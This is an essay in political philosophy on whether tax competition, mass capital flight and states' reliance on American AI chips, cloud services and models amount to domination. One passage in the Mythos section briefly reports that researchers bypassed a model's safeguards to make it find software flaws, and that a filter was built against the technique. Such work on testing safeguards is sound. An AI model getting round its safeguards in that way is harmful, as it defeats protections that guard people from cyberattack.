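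The minimum tax applies to corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15 per cent on its profits in some country, that country can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can, and failing that, other countries where the group operates can. National tax authorities collect the tax under their own laws. Agrawal divides the ways of limiting tax competition into those a government can adopt alone, those that require agreement with other governments, and those that require an outside authority such as a federal government. The minimum tax combines the first two, because countries agreed on the design but each decides whether to enact it.

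The top-up rules don't rely on goodwill. If a low-tax country charges a large multinational only 5 per cent, another country may collect the other 10 points of the 15 per cent minimum, so the low-tax country might as well collect them itself. The rules therefore take away much of the gain from undercutting other states that makes tax competition a prisoner's dilemma.

A 15 per cent floor would not have stopped Northland's first cut, though, because that cut was only to 20 per cent. If every new cut attracts 60 of the other state's base, Northland could next go from 20 to 15 per cent and collect 24 until Southland matched it, after which each would collect 15. Without a floor, a further cut to 10 per cent would briefly bring in 16, and the race would continue. The minimum tax would stop the race there, but each state would be collecting half of what it originally did. Love similarly finds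 the principles of the reform as a whole sound but thinks it redistributes too little to do much about the inequality that tax competition causes.

The floor also applies regardless of motive, unlike Dietsch and Rixen's second principle. A people that wanted a 10 per cent rate for purely domestic reasons would face the same top-up taxes as one that wanted to attract foreign profits. AIER compares the governments' agreement to the anticompetitive conduct that American law forbids to companies. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since voters, unlike a cartel's customers, can remove governments that tax too much, but each people does give something up. Jubb argues from an egalitarian position that even if supranational rules protect democratic authority overall, they transfer some of it to institutions that may not answer to any particular public and may also turn out to be bad at protecting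 equality.

The United States took part in the negotiations but never adopted the minimum tax, and in January 2025 President Donald Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. Congress then considered an extra tax on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair to American companies. In June the other G7 governments agreed that American groups should be exempt from part of the system, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider group of countries approved the exemption in January 2026. Because the United States has minimum taxes of its own, other countries can no longer collect top-up tax on profits that an American group makes outside their borders. They can still charge their domestic top-up taxes on profits made within them.

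The American government had a case for an exemption, since it had never adopted the rules and could argue that other countries were encroaching on its tax base. But it got the exemption after lawmakers had threatened a penalty that few other countries could have imposed. This looks more like domination in Pettit's sense than anything Northland did to Southland, because one state could penalize the others' choices at will and they had little control over whether it did.

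## Investors who leave a country without conspiring

Governments that undercut one another can at least meet and agree on a minimum tax. Investors never meet as a body, but they too can make a policy unaffordable by moving their money abroad, as happened in France in the early 1980s.

In May 1981 French voters elected François Mitterrand, a Socialist who had promised a break with capitalism. His government raised minimum social benefits by 25 per cent and the minimum wage by 8 per cent, and hired 170,000 public employees. It then nationalised major banks and industrial firms, shortened the working week to 39 hours, lowered the retirement age to 60 and taxed large fortunes. But in March 1983 it announced a plan to cut domestic demand by 65 billion francs. Jaarte's *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* cites economists who think mass capital flight played a central role in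 this change of course.

### What pushed France off course

France belonged to the European Monetary System (EMS), whose members kept their currencies within 2.25 per cent of agreed exchange rates. When too many people sold francs, the Banque de France had to buy them with its reserves of foreign currency. If that failed, the government had to negotiate a lower rate. It did so three times, devaluing by 3 per cent in October 1981, 5.75 per cent in June 1982 and 2.5 per cent in March 1983.

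Eloire and Dallery (2023), in *Analyser la politique économique à partir de facteurs sociaux*, used the papers of Mitterrand's advisers to reconstruct what the government feared. In November 1981 an adviser at the finance ministry warned that a growing trade deficit might lead speculators to expect another devaluation. They would then hurry to sell their francs and so cause the devaluation. By January 1983 another adviser was reporting that France's reserves consisted entirely of borrowed money. She put the country's net foreign debt in 1982 at $9 billion to $12 billion.

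These figures show how hard the franc was to defend, but not how much capital left, because people also sell a currency to pay for imports or to bet on its fall. France also had capital controls, and Galy (1986) still treated their phasing out as a prospect in *The role of capital controls in France's economic policy*. Such controls make it harder to move savings abroad, though importers can still pay foreign suppliers early and exporters can delay bringing their earnings home.

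Historians have come to doubt that markets forced a sudden U-turn. Fulla (2023) points out in *The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was* that the 1981 stimulus cost only about 1 per cent of national income, half as much as a right-wing government had spent in 1975. The finance minister, Jacques Delors, froze 15 billion francs of spending as early as October 1981, and a first austerity plan followed in June 1982. France was growing while its neighbours were stagnating or in recession, so it bought more from them than they bought from it. High American interest rates also made its debts more expensive. Mitterrand wanted to stay in the EMS partly to show West Germany that France was still committed to Europe. In March 1983 West Germany agreed to raise the value of the mark by 5.5 per cent, and Delors announced new austerity measures in exchange.

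Some of Mitterrand's advisers wanted to leave the EMS, let the franc fall and wait for a recovery abroad to revive French exports. Eloire and Dallery think this could have worked, since the American economy grew by 4.6 per cent in 1983. But Fulla reports the historian Laurent Warlouzet's view that the growing deficit would have driven France to ask the IMF for help. Eloire and Dallery attribute the decision to stay partly to a group of advisers who worked together to persuade Mitterrand. He said he was torn between building Europe and social justice.

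The fear of capital flight seems to have narrowed the government's choices without determining its final decision. It didn't prevent the nationalisations, which investors had at least as much reason to dislike as the stimulus. Some of the pressure also came from West Germany, which any theory of domination could count as a dominator because it is a state. France is therefore a poor test of whether investors can dominate a country when nobody organises them.

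### The fisherman and the two plants

Jaarte removes these complications in an invented case called Capital Flight. A newly elected government plans to nationalise major industries, raise corporate taxes and strengthen trade unions. Hundreds of investors, without consulting one another, signal that they will move their money to a neighbouring country. Their departure would cause a recession and probably make the government lose the next election, so it drops its plans.

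No single investor is rich enough to sway the government. The investors are not a group agent, because they have no procedure for making decisions together. Nor are they a latent team, since they have no shared aim and aren't waiting to support one another. On Pettit's definition, nobody dominates anyone here. Jaarte thinks the investors do dominate many of the country's citizens, and defends this with a simpler example.

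Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, and Bart fishes downstream. Either plant's waste is harmless alone, but the two combine into a compound that poisons fish. Alice and Andy, who may not know about each other, each threaten to dump their waste unless Bart pays $1,000 a month to dispose of it. Bart can't afford to lose his livelihood, and he has no legal remedy. He has to pay one of the owners, but neither can force him to choose them, because he could pay the other instead.

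Jaarte argues that Alice and Andy dominate Bart as a diffuse collective. He calls this "non-agential" domination to distinguish it from domination by an agent and from theories in which the market or some other structure dominates. The dominators are people, but they don't form an agent. We already talk about crowds this way. If people rushing out of a building after a fire alarm knock over a man in a wheelchair, we say the crowd trampled him, although nobody in it planned to.

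Republicans already accept that people can dominate others even if they've done nothing blameworthy. A gentle giant who lives beside an undefended village, for example, dominates the villagers whether he likes it or not. Jaarte thinks domination is objectionable because it harms people's status, since they can't see themselves as free and independent when others can take away their basic liberties. Bart suffers this harm and fails Pettit's eyeball test, because he must stay on good terms with at least one of two people whom he can't hold to account. Alice and Andy haven't acted together, but if they merged their companies, everyone would agree that the new company dominated Bart. Jaarte asks what difference the merger would make to Bart, who would face the same choice as before.

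The example has a flaw, because with only two plants each owner has some power over Bart. As long as Andy is ready to dump his waste, Alice decides whether Bart fishes for free or has to pay. Pettit counts replacing an option with a worse one as interference, so he could say that Alice and Andy each dominate Bart separately. Adding more plants removes the flaw. Suppose there are 1,000 plants, the poison forms if at least 500 of them dump their waste, and all of them will do so unless Bart pays. If one owner decides not to dump, waste from the other 999 plants still kills the fish. Bart would have to pay 501 owners, none of whom could ruin or save him alone. His position is then also closer to that of a government facing hundreds of investors.

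### From polluters to investors

In Jaarte's definition, an identifiable diffuse collective dominates a person if and only if its members share a propensity to behave in a way that amounts to uncontrolled interference with that person's basic liberties.

People share a behavioural propensity when it would be rational for each of them, given their own aims and beliefs, to respond to the same trigger in the same way. Some may fail to act on it, through inattention or weakness of will. For investors, the trigger is a policy that they expect to cut their profits drastically, and the response is to move their assets out of the country. Investors who would respond this way share the propensity even if they are wrong about the policy. The behaviour must also belong to a category that the public recognises, such as pollution or capital flight. Without this condition, the definition would not distinguish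 the owners of polluting plants from the customers who keep those plants in business.

This propensity amounts to interference if enough people would act on it to change what others can rationally do, even if no investor intends that result. If a tax rise would set off a recession, it is irrational for a government that wants re-election to propose it, and for voters who might lose their jobs to support it.

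Control is harder to define for a collective that has no will of its own. Jaarte proposes that the people affected have control if they can force enough of the individual members to take their interests into account. Citizens can put some pressure on investors by striking, boycotting companies or emigrating. But workers have to move to take their labour abroad, while investors can sell shares without leaving home, and most workers are in industries where a strike would do investors little damage.

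Power must also be asymmetrical to count as domination. Everyone in a modern economy depends on many strangers, but Jaarte says that this dependence is harmless when it is mutual. The voters who win an election don't dominate those who lose, because each winner and each loser have equal power over each other. Investors and other citizens don't have equal power over each other. Jaarte uses "the capitalist class" to mean people who could live comfortably on the income from productive assets. In the United States, the richest tenth of the population owns 93 per cent of stock market wealth.

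This condition probably excludes too few cases. Bryan's account of dependence implied that a village shopkeeper's customers dominate her, and Jaarte's definition seems to imply the same if they all switch to a cheaper supermarket. Jaarte could reply that the shopkeeper is also a customer, with the same power over other sellers. But that gives her no power over her own customers, who may all have secure civil service jobs.

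The last condition concerns basic liberties. Jaarte follows Pettit in including the material means to live without shame in one's own society, such as money for food, healthcare and housing, as well as political liberties like voting according to one's conscience. Power over people's material means can become power over their political liberties. If a country has no secret ballot, a landlord who can evict his tenant can tell her how to vote. Capital flight similarly threatens voters' material means, because some people would lose their jobs and there would be less tax revenue to pay for benefits. Most voters don't know whether they would be among the losers, so they have a reason not to vote for a policy that would make investors leave. The exceptions are people with well-paid jobs that would survive a recession, whom Jaarte doesn't regard as dominated.

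His victims are therefore individual citizens, and only some of them. A state has no basic liberties in this sense. Gädeke's argument about the domination of groups helps extend his account to a whole people. If citizens can raise a tax or nationalise a bank only by acting together, even citizens with secure jobs lose their part in that choice when investors make it too costly.

### Only what people actually tend to do

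Jaarte's definition has a drawback. A slave owner dominates his slave even if he would never use his power, but Jaarte's collectives dominate only through what their members actually tend to do. He has a good reason for this limit. Alice and Andy have nothing in common except their readiness to pollute. If it were enough that people could become ready to do such a thing, any number of imaginary collectives would dominate everyone.

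Jaarte's definition of domination doesn't require the harm to happen. Alice and Andy dominate Bart even while he pays one of them and the river stays clean, and investors can dominate a country whose government never provokes them. But if the investors all came to believe that patriotism required them to stay, the definition implies that they would immediately stop dominating the country, even though they could still legally leave and nobody else would have gained any control over whether they did. Republicans deny that a slave can free himself by winning over his owner, but Jaarte's definition implies that a finance minister could free a country by winning over its investors.

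Jaarte admits that his non-agential domination is just one variety of what Berlin called negative unfreedom, and says he isn't offering a complete theory of freedom. This position is consistent, but it weakens his claim to the word "domination", because republicans introduced the term to describe something Berlin's theory missed.

### Who the investors are

In her 2026 lecture slides, *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, Cordelli doubts that investors form a collective that can be accused. She observes that they often imitate one another, but writes that "Mimesis is not coordination". An investor who sells because others are selling is guessing what they will do next, as the speculators against the franc did. This is a good argument against treating investors as a group agent, but Jaarte agrees that they are not one. His account requires only that investors behave similarly, and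 imitation makes their behaviour more similar.

Her point about diverging interests is a stronger objection. A strict climate policy hurts investors in oil and helps investors in wind farms, so investors have no common propensity to leave a country that adopts one. Jaarte allows for disagreement among capitalists and expects them to be fairly united only against certain policies, such as high taxes on profits or a large increase in workers' bargaining power. If he is right, investors dominate citizens only on those questions. This narrows his thesis, but it still covers much of what left-wing governments are elected to do.

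Cordelli adds that the boundary between investors and everyone else is unclear. A nurse's pension may depend on an asset manager finding the highest return, even if that means moving her savings out of the country where she works. She can't live on her assets, so she isn't a capitalist by Jaarte's definition, but her money counts as much as anyone else's when it leaves. Jaarte could answer that small savers own little of the stock market. That is true of the United States but may be less true of a country where pension funds hold most of the shares. Where a few asset managers decide for millions of savers, it might be better to focus on those companies, which are group agents, than on a diffuse class of owners.

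Cordelli also argues that investors act under pressure. If they must seek the highest return to survive, then everyone is subject to the market rather than to the investors' whims. Jaarte considers a version of this objection in which a country raises its corporate tax and all its capitalists loyally stay. Their foreign rivals, who pay less tax, can spend more on machinery and skilled workers and charge lower prices. The loyal firms eventually go bankrupt, and the country still falls into recession. The threat to leave then seems to have made no difference.

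Jaarte replies that real markets are rarely so competitive, and that investors who are free to leave when they must will also leave when it is merely profitable. Capital can also flee within days, whereas firms may take years to lose their customers, so the threat of flight still removes options that a government would otherwise have kept for a while. These are good replies. He also argues that even if the recession would be just as bad and just as sudden without capital flight, a recession caused by flight does a special harm, because it sends the message that capitalists are entitled to bring down the economy when they don't get their way. This is less convincing, because if the investors really had no choice, their departure would express no more contempt for other citizens than a bankruptcy does.

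Cordelli thinks that nobody rules through investment, and that domination without a dominating will is incoherent. She says instead that capitalism alienates citizens. Private investors, seeking profit, decide which industries grow and which places decline, so citizens can't see their society as something they made together or would endorse. To show that alienation is a separate complaint from domination, she imagines a trustworthy and transparent computer that makes the major decisions in a person's life for good reasons. The person has nothing to fear from the computer, but she still isn't living a life of her own.

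This account describes well what is wrong with leaving a country's future to the markets, but leaves out part of what happens in cases like Capital Flight. Cordelli says that people subject to the investment process typically feel powerless and detached, and don't try to ingratiate themselves with anyone. That may be true of most citizens, but their governments do try to please investors. Mitterrand's advisers watched the monthly trade figures partly because investors were watching them too. Cordelli also says that everyone is equally subject to the process, but a person who can move her savings abroad is much less exposed than one who has only a job.

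### Getting one's way without acting

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, offers another way to connect the outcome to particular people. He argues that someone can have power without doing anything, because others anticipate what he wants. In one of his examples, a mafia boss's henchmen kill a police officer who is building a case against the boss. The boss gave no order and had never heard of the officer, but his men know the kind of thing he wants, and if he had wanted something else, they would have done that instead.

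Abizadeh calls this elicitory power. Someone has it only if they welcome the outcome and outcomes of that kind vary with their preferences. A resident who enjoys clean water from her pipes benefits from them but lacks elicitory power, because she would still get water if she preferred kombucha. Abizadeh calls elicitory power structural when someone has it because of their position in society. He reserves "agential" for power that people exercise through their intentional actions, so his distinction differs from the one between agential and structural domination.

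He applies this to investors in two cases. In the first, a capitalist owns a giant corporation and would move it abroad if taxes rose. The move would be a catastrophe for the country. The owner never says he would do it, and perhaps has never thought about it, but the government knows how such companies make decisions and keeps taxes low. Pettit's definition already covers this owner, even though his threat is silent.

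The second case involves a small business owner who can't leave the country because of family responsibilities. Hundreds of other small business owners would leave if taxes rose, so the government keeps taxes low, and he gets the low taxes he wants. His wishes have no effect on the government, but Abizadeh still says he has power, because the outcome would change if his preferences did. If small firms came to need highly educated workers, their owners would all start to want the government to raise taxes and improve schools, and it would do so to keep the mobile owners from leaving.

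This stretches the idea of power rather far. If the immobile owner alone changed his mind, taxes would not change. He gets what he wants only as long as other owners want it too. Keith Dowding would call this systematic luck, which seems a better name. Even if it is a kind of power, it isn't power over the government, because he could do nothing to harm it. Abizadeh suspects that people in the owner's position don't deserve resentment, although others may reasonably ask them to help prevent the harm.

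The mobile small owners fall somewhere in between. Abizadeh explains partial causes with the example of three assassins who push a car with a man in its boot over a cliff, when any two would have been strong enough. None of them was necessary and none could have done it alone, but each was a partial cause of the man's death. An investor who joins a mass departure is likewise a partial cause of the recession. Each investor may therefore bear some responsibility, but none is a dominator, because none could interfere with the government alone. On Abizadeh's theory, the case is one of agential domination only where an investor is large enough to matter individually.

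His theory still suggests a way to recover some of what Jaarte gave up. Jaarte thinks that only the present tendencies of its members hold a diffuse collective together. But investors also share a position, since they own capital that they can move. In Abizadeh's story about schools, their preferences change completely and the government still has to follow them. A power that survives such a change is closer to a slave owner's than the power in Jaarte's definition is. But it depends on the investors changing their minds together. When their interests diverge, as in Cordelli's example of climate policy, the government gets conflicting signals and has more freedom to decide for itself.

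### Domination or something close to it

Jaarte lets sceptical readers call the phenomenon "quasi-domination" as long as they agree that it is objectionable for the same reasons as domination. His main argument for treating the two alike is that a merger between Alice and Andy would change nothing for Bart. But Bart would lose his alternative. Disposing of the waste costs $1,000 a month. If Alice demanded $3,000, Bart could pay Andy $1,000 instead, so neither of them can charge much more than the cost. The merged company could demand $3,000, or require Bart to vote for its favourite candidate. He might face the same choice on the day of the merger, but from then on he would be exposed to whatever the company decided to ask for.

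Similarly, a cartel of investors that controlled most of a country's capital could insist that the government dismiss a minister or change its foreign policy. Investors who act separately leave when staying costs them money, so they can block only policies that threaten their returns. Greece's official lenders could make a loan conditional on its rules for Sunday trading and pharmacy ownership. Bondholders with no common representative could hardly have done that.

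This difference is real, and it is the one Pettit cares about when he says that a slave is wronged by having a master. "Quasi-domination" therefore seems the more accurate word for what Jaarte describes. The wrong can still be serious. The policies that investors can block include taxes, labour law and public ownership, which are often what an election was about, and a voter who has to give them up for fear of losing her job has lost a good deal of her say in how she is governed. In some ways her position is worse than that of someone with a master, because she has nobody to bargain with. In March 1983, Delors could bargain with West Germany, which was willing to revalue the mark in return for a commitment to austerity, but he could not have made a deal with the people selling francs, who had not asked him for anything.

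## States that depend on foreign AI models, chips and cloud services

A government that relies on advanced AI usually knows whom to approach, because a handful of companies supply most of it, while a government that worries about investors may not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most of them rent out computing power over the internet as cloud services, so a ministry that has never bought an AI chip can still depend on them.

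### Who owns the chips and who makes them

The world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a processor released in 2022, according to January 2026 data reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's work, estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power for the most advanced AI, China 15 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent.

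National shares depend on whether data centres are counted by owner or by location, since, as Epoch AI points out, a company may build them outside its home country. Epoch AI's figures for China also leave out smuggled chips. The owner's nationality probably matters more than the location in determining who could dominate whom. American law binds Microsoft wherever its machines are, though a host government could at least seize them.

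According to MUFG, Nvidia controls more than 80 per cent of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. It designs them in California, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Huawei is the main Chinese alternative, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. Poleg finds from Epoch's database that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the leading models.

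The United States also depends on other countries, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, but it can hurt them in return, while most states have nothing comparable to withhold.

### Eighteen allies and everyone else

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could get advanced chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could get practically none. Each of the remaining countries, well over a hundred, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Poland, Portugal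 and Greece were in the middle tier, although they share a single market with Germany and France, which were in the top tier.

The bureau's rule limited the chip sales that Nvidia and Polish companies could agree on, even though both sides wanted to trade. It applied even to chips made in Taiwan, because American export law covers many foreign products that depend on American technology. The euro-area finance ministers could say in 2015 that declining to lend to Greece wasn't interference. The bureau couldn't make the same defence, because it was restricting sales between others rather than declining to sell something of its own.

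Congress or an American court could have stopped the bureau, and Nvidia lobbied hard against the rule. Poland had much less influence. It could complain, as the European Commission did on its behalf, or accept Washington's terms for a higher cap.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Foreign displeasure evidently mattered, but only because a new American administration chose to give it weight. Poland never had to live under the cap, but the bureau kept the legal power to impose another. Poland's position closely resembles that of a slave whose kind owner chooses not to interfere but still could. Also on 13 May, the bureau warned companies that using Huawei's most advanced AI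 chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, which made Huawei a riskier alternative to American suppliers.

### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes and genocide on behalf of more than 120 member states. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14203 of 6 February 2025 authorised sanctions against people who work for the court, and its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first to be sanctioned. Later that month, Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) raised the question of what would happen to the prosecutor's AI tools and online platform for submitting evidence if American suppliers had to withdraw. Microsoft was a key technology partner of his office.

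Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, according to the Associated Press report *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025). He also lost the use of his bank accounts in Britain, his home country.

Microsoft disputes this. Its president, Brad Smith, told reporters that nothing the company did had ended its services to the ICC, according to JusticeInfo. His statement was about the court and doesn't settle what happened to one man's account. A Microsoft director, Hugh Milward, later told a British parliamentary committee that the ICC, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off the email. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company then asked to correct that evidence.

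The charge of domination doesn't depend on who closed the account, which may never be clear. Milward also said that Microsoft, the court and the American government had discussed the matter. If the court gave up the account to keep its supplier out of trouble, it was adjusting its conduct to what the American government might do. That government could threaten any American company that served a sanctioned person, and Microsoft could stop serving the court. Microsoft might have challenged the sanctions before an American judge, but the court's member states had no comparable way to hold either Microsoft or the American government to account.

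The International Criminal Court has started to move away from Microsoft. TechSpot reports that the court has confirmed it will replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, a European package. This protects the court's documents better than its judges, because sanctions also cut judges off from services unrelated to office software. The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026) reports that sanctioned judges were losing such everyday services by February 2026. In August, the United States added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, to its sanctions list, according to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026).

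Microsoft can also act without government orders. After the Guardian published allegations about an Israeli military unit, Microsoft reviewed them and disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft is a company and that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". Many people who were angry about Khan's email welcomed the decision. But a private company had still made a decision about a state's defence ministry, and its supporters had no more control over that decision than its opponents.

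### Which governments got Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

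Before June, Britain was the only foreign government known to have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, through its AI Security Institute, according to the news report *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. The European Commission had asked for access for weeks without success. The Decoder reports that Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

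The American administration also weighed in on who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and objected to wider distribution, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists France, India, Japan and South Korea, all friendly to the United States, among those countries. Most of the new organisations ran or supplied critical infrastructure. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also offered access, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO got access.

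Anthropic may have dominated the governments it left out, although a company that declines to sell a new product doesn't normally interfere with anyone, and releasing this one to everybody could have been reckless. Germany lost nothing it owned, but its further complaint was that it was now exposed to Anthropic and to everyone Anthropic had given access. The software in German hospitals and power stations had the same flaws whether or not German officials could look for them, and the American government, which was testing Mythos with its national security departments, could look. Anthropic reduced this exposure by reporting flaws to the people who maintain the software, since a repair to Linux protects German users as well, but Germany had no way to require Anthropic to do so.

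The clearest interference came in June. On the 9th, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter containing the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

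The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company secured the model's return by building a new filter for the reported technique and offering American officials earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power for their research. By then, some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its foreign partners.

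Anthropic thus had some influence over the outcome, but a ministry abroad that had built a service on Fable could only wait or rewrite the service for another model. The government hadn't published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so the ministry couldn't read the decision that had shut it out. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set by statute. That would be an improvement, but mainly for Americans, because they elect the legislature that would write the statute.

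Britain's privileged position was also fragile. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, though comparable American organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so one refusal may not amount to a policy. But British officials had no right to that access either, and a critic quoted in the article says an institute "has no teeth" if it relies on companies to volunteer their models.

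### What Washington argued about its own supplier

The American government has made a similar complaint about Anthropic. Early in 2026, talks broke down over how the Pentagon could use the company's AI in classified work (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had usually reserved for foreign adversaries.

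The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and a federal appeals court accepted this argument by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In mid-November the appeals court's ruling still stood, and Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

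The US government made this argument to win a lawsuit, and the Californian ruling is a reason to doubt that security was its only motive. The argument is still good, and it applies more strongly to other countries. The United States can regulate Anthropic, sue it or order it to stop exporting, and it can sign contracts with Anthropic's American rivals. If depending on Anthropic is risky for a government with all those powers, it must be riskier for one that has none of them. Washington objects that Anthropic might refuse its orders, but a foreign government also has to worry that Anthropic will obey orders from Washington.

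### Hubs that nobody built as weapons

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, offer the best-known explanation of how the United States came to hold this kind of power. They observe that networks often grow lopsided, although many people expected globalisation to decentralise power. A bank that joins a payment system wants to be where the other banks already are, so each new member makes the largest hub more attractive to the next. The result is a few hubs that everybody uses, most of them in the United States and a small number of other countries.

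A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can use that authority. It can then gather information from what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny other states access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their cases is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Their other case is the internet, where the United States was well placed to collect information but had weaker institutions for cutting others off.

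AI supply has grown in much the same way. Customers chose Nvidia's chips partly because programmers already knew its software, and they chose large cloud companies because these were cheap and reliable. None of them meant to give Washington power over Poland or the ICC. The June order used a chokepoint. A panopticon is also possible, because requests to a model such as Fable travel to its supplier's servers, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for thirty days. It does this to catch people who try to defeat the safeguards, but an American court can demand stored data.

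The structure explains how the power arose, but particular agents hold it, so these are cases of agential domination. Suppose the structure stayed the same, but Washington had bound itself by an enforceable treaty not to cut off Polish customers, and Microsoft could withdraw a service only after long notice and an independent appeal. Poland would use the same chips and the same cloud, but it would be less at their mercy. This fits Pettit and Lovett's facilitation view, that structures help agents to dominate. It also fits Laborde's account of institution-based domination, as did the European Central Bank's power over Greek banks in 2015. These cases also involve what Gädeke calls peripheral agents. When a British citizen loses the use of his British bank accounts because of American sanctions, people who have no quarrel with him help to make the American government's power effective.

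It is harder to say which agent is in charge. In the forum *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), Maha Rafi Atal argues that the owners of technology companies want to be something like sovereigns and are capturing the state for that purpose. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler reply that the state often conscripts the companies for its own strategic ends. The June order supports Taggart and Schindler, because Anthropic thought the order unjustified but obeyed it within hours. Microsoft's decision about the Israeli unit is closer to the power that worries Atal. Whichever is in charge, a government that depends on these companies is exposed both to the company and to the state that can overrule it. It gains little when the two disagree, as their dispute in June left every foreign user without the model for more than two weeks.

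### Open models, rival suppliers and computing at home

One reply is that a state can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy and run. No supplier can switch off a copy on a government's own machines, so this gives real protection against domination, whatever the supplier later wants. Such models are also good enough for a lot of work. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could find the same flaws that were in the Amazon report that led to the June order.

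It could not do everything Mythos could. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to twelve months, and some of them may publish the weights. A state that relies on open models may then be only months behind, but it will fall behind again after the next release, and a few months can matter a lot in cybersecurity. The state also needs chips to run the model, and it has no right to a newer version from the developer.

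Rival suppliers also help dependent states. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that OpenAI agreed to share its cybersecurity model with the European Commission's AI Office while Anthropic was keeping the Commission waiting. Competition can change a company's terms even for ordinary customers. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps the Chinese Kimi 3, with making Anthropic keep Fable in its subscriptions.

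But this protects a state from companies much more than from the government that has authority over them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A country that can choose among American suppliers is in some ways like the nineteenth-century worker who could leave any employer but still had to find another. If the country adds a Chinese supplier, it can turn to one power when the other cuts it off, but it also becomes exposed to a second government and may anger Washington.

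The most ambitious remedy is to own the computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to restrict a continent that already holds a meaningful share of it. The argument has some merit, because a chip in a French data centre keeps working after an export ban, so a large stock gives Europe several years to find a substitute. But most of the chips would still come from Nvidia, and a stock that Europe cannot replenish loses value with each new generation.

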